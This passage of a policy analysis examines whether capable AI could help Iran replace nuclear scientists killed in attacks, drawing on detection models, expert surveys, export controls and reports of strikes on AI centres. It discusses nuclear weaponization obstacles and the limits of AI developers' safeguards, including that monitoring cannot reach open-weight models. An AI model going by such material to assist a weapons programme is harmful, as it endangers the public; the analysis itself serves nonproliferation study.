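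D rises by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh. P grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the time in years and g is the growth rate. The three main scenarios differ only in g. The slow rate matches the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images. The middle rate reflects the doubling of computer chips' power roughly every two years, and the 25 months between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3. The fast rate is based on an observation that some AI abilities double every seven months. None of these rates comes from measuring how much AI helps with nuclear work.

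| Scenario | Assumed doubling time | Years until P overtakes D | Undetected attempts expected in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 | 0.17 | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 | 0.26 | 23% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 | 0.40 | 33% |

A short calculation nearly reproduces these results. The model assumes that about ten capable countries each have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret attempt in any year, which gives 0.05 attempts a year worldwide. Detection is almost certain until P overtakes D. Soon afterwards its probability falls to a minimum of 10 per cent, so about nine attempts in ten go undetected. The expected number of undetected attempts is roughly 0.05 × 0.9 × the years that remain after P overtakes D. This gives 0.17 in the slow scenario, where 3.7 years remain, and 0.40 in the fast scenario, where 8.9 years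 remain.

The risk is higher if states try more often when hiding looks easy. Allison and Herzog let the rate of attempts rise to up to four times its normal level once P is far ahead. In the fast scenario, this raises the chance of at least one undetected attempt from 33 to 76 per cent.

These percentages estimate how likely outsiders are to notice an attempt to build a bomb, not how long the bomb would take or how well AI could replace people. The formulas have no variable for a programme's experts, so a state that had lost eleven scientists would get the same result as one that had lost none. Allison and Herzog say the model is not meant to predict the future. It shows how much the results depend on the pace of AI progress, if the other assumptions are roughly right.

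### Technology that states fail to absorb

The political scientist Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that gaining access to a technology is only the first of four stages. The users must then put it into regular use, which requires tacit knowledge and a suitable organisation. Next they must change their existing systems to make room for it, which is hard in large, complicated programmes. Finally, other states react with export controls, sabotage or closer monitoring. Because a technology can fail at any stage, Montgomery expects new technologies to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons.

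Montgomery's main example is A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later helped Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain the designers' choices. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete a centrifuge design, while countries that developed a simpler type themselves took an average of two. Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how to use what he had given them.

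The network also exposed its customers. They all used the same parts, so Western intelligence agencies knew what to look for. What the agencies learned led to tighter export controls and, in Iran, helped the saboteurs. Montgomery concludes that, contrary to what one would expect, the spread of this technology slowed the programmes overall.

The example is better evidence that a lack of expertise delays a programme than that it makes one fail. North Korea chose a better design and was probably making its own parts by 2009. Iran struggled for years, but by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Poor plans and inexperienced staff held the Iranians back until they had gained the experience themselves.

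Unlike a stolen plan, a language model can also answer questions. The user can ask it for the reasons behind a choice, which Khan's plans did not include, and ask again if the answer is confusing. This helps only if the reasons it gives are the real ones. A convincing but invented explanation may leave the user worse off than a plan that is obviously incomplete. Montgomery does not discuss this possibility. His short passage on AI is mostly about detection, which he thinks AI will help, at least at first.

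Allison and Herzog reply to him that AI is unlike the specialised machinery of earlier cases because ordinary people already use it, so a state is likely to have skilled users before its weapons programme needs them. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers formed the core of the military's drone operations.

The reply is convincing about getting started with AI, since an engineer who uses a chatbot every day needs no special training to use one at work. It is less convincing about AI replacing experts. The Ukrainian hobbyists had spent years practising much the same skill that the army needed, but an Iranian engineer who is good at using AI may still be unable to judge whether its advice about an unfamiliar weapons problem is sound.

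### What weapons experts expected

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study of AI and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, is the broadest survey of specialist opinion. Bajema and Zarka work at linked non-proliferation centres in California and Vienna. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, paid for the research. The Vienna centre released the report in January 2026, although its cover is dated September 2025.

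The researchers used a literature review and interviews to write a survey of about 150 questions covering every stage of weapons development. Participants answered only the parts that matched their expertise, and between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question. Most participants came from the United States and allied countries. At a workshop afterwards, experts from government, universities and industry discussed the findings and imagined how events might develop over the next five to ten years.

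Bajema and Zarka chose to rely on opinion because there are few historical cases of AI in weapons programmes to study. Their main conclusion is that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It could speed up some of the work, but mainly for states that already have expertise and resources. Their discussion of nuclear weapons is headed "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", because AI cannot supply fissile material or replace hands-on experience.

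The experts thought AI might reduce the need for skilled people but would not eliminate it. They expected AI to be most useful to experienced staff who could interpret its answers and spot mistakes. Many said that anyone who needed AI to answer basic technical questions was probably not ready to put the answers into practice. AI might even require new tacit knowledge, because teams would have to learn how to work with it.

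They also saw an organisational problem. People who build advanced AI systems seldom work in the same teams as people who know nuclear engineering, and the two groups have different training and habits. Bureaucracy can also keep them apart. A government could order them to cooperate, but if the programme is secret, more people would then know about it.

The study's appendix differs slightly from the rest. It suggests that AI might matter more to countries newly trying to build nuclear weapons than to established nuclear powers, which have already solved most of their problems. Combined with other new technologies, AI might also help these new entrants overcome a lack of tacit knowledge. This fits the main conclusion if "newly trying" means a country that has capable engineers but no finished weapon. Such a country still has things to learn and has people able to learn them, and Iran fits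 that description better than most.

The study has limits as evidence. Its summary reports what "most respondents" thought but gives no percentages, and few people answered each question. Many of the people consulted advise governments, so they may share assumptions. Bajema and Zarka warn that nuclear experts, whose field changes slowly, may be too complacent about AI. They add that if AI came to match human knowledge in every field, a weapons programme's need for tacit knowledge could fall much faster.

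In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (July 2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter, like Allison and Herzog, expect AI to help most where there is already a good deal of expertise. They stress the physical obstacles to building nuclear weapons but say that AI could "eventually" help technically advanced states past some of the difficulties of weaponization. Their source for this is Allison and Herzog's article, so it is not independent support. They also think the usual fear, of terrorists or a weak state using AI to build a bomb, should not dominate the discussion.

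### Secret records and surviving experts

A weapons programme keeps much of what it learns in secret files. Israel and researchers have published some extracts from Iran's Nuclear Archive, but the rest is not in the training data of public AI models. Bajema and Zarka call this lack of data one of the main limits on AI in weapons work. General models are trained on a great deal of published physics, which Iranian scientists can also read, but on very little about what went wrong in a particular secret project.

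Iran is in a better position than a country starting from nothing, because it apparently still has copies of some of its records. Bajema and Zarka think that states with their own secret data, strong technical staff and the money for custom systems have the most to gain from AI. But the Amad Plan ended in 2003, and its papers contain only what someone thought to write down.

Somebody also has to judge whether the AI system's answers are right. Experienced specialists are best able to do that, so AI is more useful to a programme that still has some of them than to one that has lost them all. The young physicists in the Livermore experiment had the same difficulty judging their own design.

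An AI system that explains its answers clearly and confidently might make this worse, because an inexperienced team could trust it too much, much as young American designers trusted their calculations too much. A secret programme also has fewer outsiders who might notice the mistake.

Iran probably still has some people who could do this checking, since most of the scientists whom Israel had mapped presumably survived the June 2025 war. If a few of the survivors have real experience of weaponization, AI could take over some of the routine teaching and let each of them supervise more beginners. That would help significantly, but only while the veterans stay alive and can meet their students.

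### Developers' safeguards

Developers of the leading models train them to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons. A company that runs its model online can also monitor how customers use it and close their accounts. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (August 2025) reported that the NNSA, the American warhead agency, was working with Anthropic on a tool to determine whether an AI system was giving out knowledge of nuclear weapons that someone could misuse.

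The government's help matters because much of the information that makes an answer dangerous is secret, and a company's staff may not recognise it. Such a tool also has to avoid blocking reactor engineers, doctors and students, whose work uses much of the same science, and a stricter tool will block more of them.

A company will also sometimes limit the release of a valuable model because of what people might do with it. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. The reason was cybersecurity, so the restriction is not evidence that the model could help with nuclear weapons.

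These measures depend largely on each company's choices. Shaw and colleagues report that some leading developers have hired staff to think about security, but that qualified people are scarce and competition for them is strong. Many companies and investors do not yet see preventing the spread of nuclear weapons as their responsibility. The most careful developers' safeguards are therefore a poor guide to those of the industry as a whole.

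### Sanctions, computing power and exposure

Iran also has more trouble than most countries getting access to advanced AI. The main American developers do not offer their services there, and American export controls forbid the sale of advanced AI chips to Iran. These controls make it hard for Iran to train a leading model of its own, but they are less of an obstacle to using a model that somebody else has trained, because that takes far less computing power.

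Specially made systems require more resources. Bajema and Zarka say that whether a state can build and run them depends partly on computing equipment, well-organised data, technical staff and a reliable electricity supply. Iran has good programmers, but it has had serious power shortages in recent years. Its government would have to decide whether to give a weapons programme scarce chips and AI specialists that other parts of the armed forces also want.

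Access to online services can also disappear suddenly. Iran's government shut down most of the country's internet connections for about a week in November 2019, and again for several days during the June 2025 war. Officials may keep some connections open for favoured institutions, but a team that depended on a foreign AI service might still lose it during a war, just when it had also lost colleagues.

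The people running a secret programme would probably worry more about exposure than inconvenience. The company that runs an online model can record users' questions, which show what the users don't know. Iran's leaders already suspect that Israel has informants among their scientists, so they would have good reason to forbid staff from discussing secret work with a model hosted abroad.

Keeping everything on Iranian computers would avoid that risk but make the programme's knowledge easier to steal. Managers of secret programmes usually divide knowledge among many people so that no one can betray all of it. An AI system meant to replace lost experts would need much of that knowledge in one place. Bajema and Zarka warn that the more secret nuclear information a state stores digitally, the more an attacker can steal. Israel had to physically remove the Nuclear Archive in 2018, but an attacker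 could copy a digital collection without anyone in Tehran noticing. Iran also learned from Stuxnet that saboteurs can reach its computers, and an AI system altered to give subtly wrong answers might mislead an inexperienced team for months.

### What open-weight models change

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer, so the developer cannot see how people use it, close their accounts or take the model back. Anthropic and the American government were developing monitoring tools, but tools of this kind work only when a company runs the model. A downloaded model also keeps working during a network shutdown, and its users do not have to send their questions abroad.

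The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap stays the same, keeping the most capable models closed delays a state's access to a given level of ability by only months. The delay can still be useful because it gives developers and governments time to find out what a new model can do before others release something similar.

Allison and Herzog want governments to extend export controls to open-weight models that someone could adapt for weapons work. Such controls would have to apply before a developer publishes a model, since nobody can recall every copy afterwards. They would also need support from several countries, because the developers are in different countries.

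In Montgomery's terms, open-weight models largely solve the problem of access, because they weaken the limits that foreign companies and governments can impose, but they leave the later stages as hard as before. A model run in Iran would still lack most of the information in the country's secret records, and it could not provide fissile material or give a beginner years of practice. Iran would still need people who could recognise a wrong answer.

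### Evidence about Iran

None of these studies describes Iran, or any other state, using AI to replace lost weapons experts. Allison and Herzog mention Iran only as a reason to take the danger seriously. Bajema and Zarka report that several nuclear-armed states are trying out or already using AI to support command and control, which does not involve replacing weapons scientists.

Some of the people who died in the June 2025 war, including Majid Tajan Jari, worked on AI. This is not evidence that the nuclear programme was using AI, because AI specialists in Iran work on many civilian and military subjects.

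The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no weapons programme is using AI to rebuild expertise. Training new staff with AI would not require unusual imports or a large building that satellites could detect. Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, and even full inspections of declared nuclear material would not normally cover what scientists ask an AI. Foreign governments would probably learn of such training only from an informant, an intercepted message or a stolen file.

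## Would capable AI make killing scientists less effective?

Capable AI would probably make killing scientists somewhat less effective at removing knowledge from a weapons programme. It would do less to offset the fear and disruption that killings cause, and it also helps attackers find their targets. If a programme is waiting for fissile material or an order to build a bomb, training successors faster with AI may not bring the bomb any closer.

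### Lost knowledge

In the invented example of the dead weapons expert, replacing him took 24 months: 4 for recruitment, 8 for the written material, 9 for practice and 3 to fit into the team. With 6 months of slack, the delay was 18 months. If AI halved the time spent on the written material, the successor would be ready in 20 months and the delay would fall to 14.

Mass killing and threats could make recruitment much slower, because fewer candidates would be left and they would have more reason to refuse. If recruitment took 16 months instead of 4, the delay would be 30 months without AI and 26 with it. AI would still save four months, but the slower recruitment would add twelve.

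| Situation | Delay without AI | Delay with AI |
|---|---|---|
| One expert dies | 18 months | 14 months |
| Killings and threats lengthen recruitment to 16 months | 30 months | 26 months |
| A deputy already knows the written material | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fissile material takes so long that the task has 24 months of slack | None | None |

A programme with a trained deputy gains nothing from this kind of AI, because the deputy already knows what it would teach. AI therefore helps most where managers have prepared badly for a loss. When fissile material is the bottleneck, the successor is ready in time with or without AI. In a narrow range in between, AI would eliminate a short delay, for example a two-month delay in a programme with 22 months of slack.

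AI also makes less difference when a country's leaders have not yet ordered a bomb, because the programme can recruit successors and let them read in the meantime. If Iran's leaders have not given that order, the months that AI saves on reading would matter only if the order came soon after the deaths.

The result depends mostly on which stages AI shortens. Even an AI that taught written material perfectly could save only 8 of the 24 months, leaving a delay of 10 months. To remove nearly all of the delay, AI would also have to replace the 9 months of practice, and there is little evidence so far that it can. If it did both, the delay after a single death would be one month. After mass killings and threats, it would be 13 months, because the programme would still have to find someone to take the job.

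A stronger AI system might remove the need to search for a replacement by letting a surviving colleague take over the dead expert's task. The colleague would not have to be recruited or join a new team. He would need 4 months for the written material and 9 for practice, and the delay would be 7 months. This assumes that he has time to spare from his own work. The calculation would not apply if an AI system could do the expert's job by itself and the team could check its answers.

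AI could also lengthen the delay caused by an expert's death. If it gave a wrong answer that an inexperienced team took five months to discover, the team would lose more than the four months it had saved. And if AI speeded up the rest of the programme, the dead expert's task would have less slack. If everything else finished three months sooner, his death would cause a delay of 17 months instead of 14, measured from the new, earlier target. The bomb would be no later than before, but the finished work would wait longer for his task to be completed.

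The best argument that AI would help little comes from the Irregular Warfare Initiative commentary. It reports that Israeli intelligence concluded years ago that possibly fewer than forty Iranians had the combined knowledge that weaponization requires. The commentary places the most specific knowledge in "perhaps a dozen minds". If so few people had it and never recorded it, a language model would have almost nothing to learn from. However, Israel reportedly mapped about 100 scientists, and Iran apparently kept copies of some records. Even according to the commentary, Iran can rebuild with enough time and outside help.

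### Fear and disruption

AI might reduce the number of people who have to accept the danger of secret work, though it does not make the work itself safer. A programme that needs fewer recruits can choose the most loyal candidates, and its enemies have fewer people to target or turn into informants.

Suppose, as another invented example, that each member of a secret team has a 2 per cent chance of betraying it in any year, independently of the others. In a team of 50, the chance of at least one betrayal that year is 64 per cent. If AI let 20 people do the same work, the chance would fall to 33 per cent. But an attack that killed 11 people would then remove more than half of the team instead of about a fifth. Each informant would probably also know more, because each person would do a larger part of the project.

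Nobody has shown that AI could shrink a weapons team by that much. The team would also need AI specialists, who would be new people to vet and protect. A smaller team is still probably an advantage for a programme that mainly fears infiltration, but it may be a liability if the enemy already knows who most of the members are.

AI could reduce what the Iranian programme loses by keeping its surviving scientists in hiding. If students learned the written material from an AI system, they would have to risk visiting an expert in a safe house only for the skills he must show them in person. The programme would still need somewhere for the students to practise.

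Killings may frighten recruits away, but Jordan and Whitlark warn in their Georgia Tech article that they can also turn scientists into martyrs and strengthen support for the government. Recruitment might then take little longer than before, or even become easier. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is stronger in Iran, so the 16 months in the example could be much too high.

A manager is harder for AI to replace. Software can track tasks and records, but a new head of SPND still has to persuade other agencies to cooperate and win the trust of Iran's leaders. A defection could be equally disruptive. The Irregular Warfare Initiative commentary urges the United States to offer Iran's surviving scientists a way out, as it once did for Soviet weapons experts, and calls those in hiding "uniquely susceptible". A small team that relied on AI would have fewer people who might accept, but each departure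 would leave a larger gap.

### How AI helps the attacker

Israel used AI to sort intelligence before the June 2025 war, according to an Associated Press report carried by Euronews as *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025). An officer involved in choosing people and sites to attack said AI helped Israelis search quickly through large amounts of data, in an effort that began in October 2024. The officer's task was to list generals. Another official said the Mossad relied on spies as well as AI to identify top nuclear scientists. The reporters could not verify all of these claims, and the report does not show how much AI contributed to the choice of any particular scientist.

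Officials made larger claims in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). They described a new classified system that searched for clues to the whereabouts of Iran's leaders, and called it one of the most consequential advances in espionage of the past decade. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer, said AI had let Israel use data that was "previously impossible to process". The officials said human informants still mattered. The article is about political and military leaders, but a state could presumably use a similar system to look for scientists.

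Finding people faster does not make killing them more effective. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by late March 2026 the Israeli military had counted more than 250 senior Iranian officials killed since that war began. More militant subordinates had often replaced them, and Israeli officials described the government as battered but stable. Ariel Levite, an expert on Israeli security at the Carnegie Endowment, said Israel had gone too far in making assassination "a strategy as opposed to an occasional operational necessity".

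To target a scientist, an attacker has to know what he can do as well as where he lives. Tobey thinks this takes close knowledge of a programme's daily work and the problems its staff are trying to solve. AI might help analysts gain that knowledge, but it would depend on the same incomplete intelligence. A quick search could also produce a longer list of names with weaker evidence against each, which would endanger more people who have nothing to do with weapons.

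AI could still help the attacker more than it helps the programme. In the example, mass killing and threats add 12 months to recruitment, while AI takes 4 months off the reading. If better intelligence from AI made the threats more believable, killing could delay the programme more than it did before either side had AI. The numbers are invented, so they show only that progress in AI need not favour the programme, not which effect is larger in practice.

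### AI specialists and computing centres

If AI began to replace lost expertise, an attacker might target the people and computers that provide the AI. No state is confirmed to have killed someone because of his work on AI, but Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, has accused Israel of killing Ali Ehsanian for that reason. Ehsanian, who died in the French city of Nice on 28 March 2026, worked on machine learning and wireless networks and had cooperated with Iran's defence ministry during his military service.

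*Iranian AI pioneer killed, Tehran blames Mossad* (Bar, 2026) reports that French police said the case was unsolved and did not rule out murder. Iran's foreign ministry linked it to the killings of two other Iranians in France and spoke of racism as well as terrorism, which does not fit well with a campaign against AI researchers. The death of the AI specialist Majid Tajan Jari in June 2025 is also weak evidence of one, because it is unclear whether he was a target.

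Attacks on computing centres are much better documented. On 6 April 2026, an air strike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The university's president said in an open letter that the strike had destroyed servers and research data accumulated over decades (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). According to *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* (Hearst, 2026), the building housed an AI centre whose staff had spent two years training models in Persian. A student who worked there told Hearst that the centre had no military connection.

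Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian universities, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Ramezani (2026), in *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, writes that sanctions and expert analysis suggest the line between civilian and military research at Sharif is blurred. That makes a military motive plausible, but it does not establish that the AI centre was the reason for the strike, and no one has published evidence that the centre helped the nuclear programme.

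Iran has attacked computing centres too. On 1 March 2026 its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that analysts linked the attacks to AI's growing strategic role, but the same buildings also supported banking and payments.

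The UAE responded much as Iran did with its scientists. It is replacing plans for one huge AI campus with smaller, hardened sites in different places, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

Destroying computers would be less effective than killing experts, because a programme can keep copies of an AI model and its training data in several places, which it cannot do with a person's experience. An attack on a data centre would set a weapons programme back only if it destroyed the only copy of a model or its data, or chips that the country could not replace. Losing chips could be serious for Iran, which cannot easily buy advanced ones, although a small team running a finished model might not need a large data centre.

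Soon after the June 2025 war, the American legal scholar Frazier (2025) argued in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* that AI experts could become targets, as nuclear scientists had. He pointed out that the United States protects its chips, data, algorithms and energy supply, but has no clear plan for protecting AI experts. He suggested a voluntary scheme modelled on witness protection, subsidies for companies that guard their staff, and a channel for companies to share warnings with the FBI and other agencies. Witness protection costs just over $80,000 a year per person, and he expected protecting well-known people to cost more.

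Frazier recognises that most nuclear weapons scientists work for a state, while most AI experts work for private companies on mainly commercial products. He considers their status under the laws of war unclear. He also warns that a government that watches over its experts can become a danger to them, as when the Soviet government arrested the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov in 1940.

Frazier's evidence that a few AI experts are irreplaceable is the weak point in his argument. He cites enormous signing bonuses and the billions that investors have given to one researcher's company. These sums show how highly companies and investors value a researcher, but not how long it would take to replace one. His warning about fear is more persuasive. He thinks an attack on a handful of researchers might lead others to leave the field or move to a country that protected them better.

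### Export controls, inspection and negotiated limits

Measures that restrict a programme's material keep much of their value even if AI makes its experts easier to replace, because training a successor does not produce uranium. Iran's existing uranium is the most urgent problem. The IAEA estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025 and can no longer establish how much remains, where it is or what form it is in, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). If Iran can recover that uranium, weaponization could become the bottleneck again, and the months that AI saves on training would matter.

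The Irregular Warfare Initiative commentary strongly supports the killings but still accepts that the uranium will eventually need an "inspection-based resolution". It says the strikes bought time but "did not buy a solution". If AI shortens that time, less remains for the diplomacy and pressure that are supposed to follow.

Fast progress in AI could also weaken detection. Allison and Herzog used their model of hiding and detection to test a large, early investment in monitoring, with big improvements in the first, third and sixth years. The table compares this investment with the smaller improvements they normally assume. The dates when hiding overtakes detection despite the investment follow from their formulas.

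| Scenario | Years until hiding overtakes detection, normally | With the investment | Chance of an undetected attempt in ten years, normally | With the investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 | More than 10 | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 | 7.2 | 23% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 | 1.4 | 33% | 32% |

In the fastest scenario, hiding improves so quickly that better monitoring gains only a few months. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then achieve more by limiting the spread of powerful models and giving states fewer reasons to want the bomb. Judging by the percentages, which are not forecasts, an AI system good enough to replace weapons experts might also be good enough to make inspection harder, in which case a government could not simply stop killing scientists and rely on detection instead.

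AI will help inspectors and intelligence agencies too. Allison and Herzog describe software that searches trade and financial records for illicit purchases, and IAEA efforts to use AI in remote monitoring. They fear that official bodies will adopt such tools slowly. Monitoring will also remain better at finding enrichment than weaponization.

Killing scientists can damage these other tools. Tobey compares inspection to assembling a mosaic and says that without access to a programme's people, inspectors would lack half the tiles. He also expects killings to make a negotiated settlement harder and a programme more secretive, which deprives governments of the information they need to enforce export controls. A programme's use of AI does not reduce this damage. If AI shortens the delay that a killing causes, the attacker does the same damage to these tools but delays the programme less.

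Tobey thought that secretly killing scientists would probably set a nuclear program back for less time than bombing a plant, but that a state could deny the killings and so run less risk of retaliation. Israel gave up that political advantage in June 2025, when it claimed the killings and bombed nuclear plants at the same time.

Efforts to recruit informants can also hinder inspections. When Western governments pressed Iran to readmit inspectors in November 2026, it cited its security concerns and an American reward for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran may have been looking for an excuse, which the reward helped provide.

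Negotiated limits influence a government's intentions. A government that has decided against a bomb has no use for new weapons experts, however quickly AI could train them. But AI might make the government more likely to reverse that decision by making a bomb look easier to build, so an agreement would need regular checks on nuclear material and some lasting benefit for Iran. Those checks are not happening at present. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the IAEA on 19 November.
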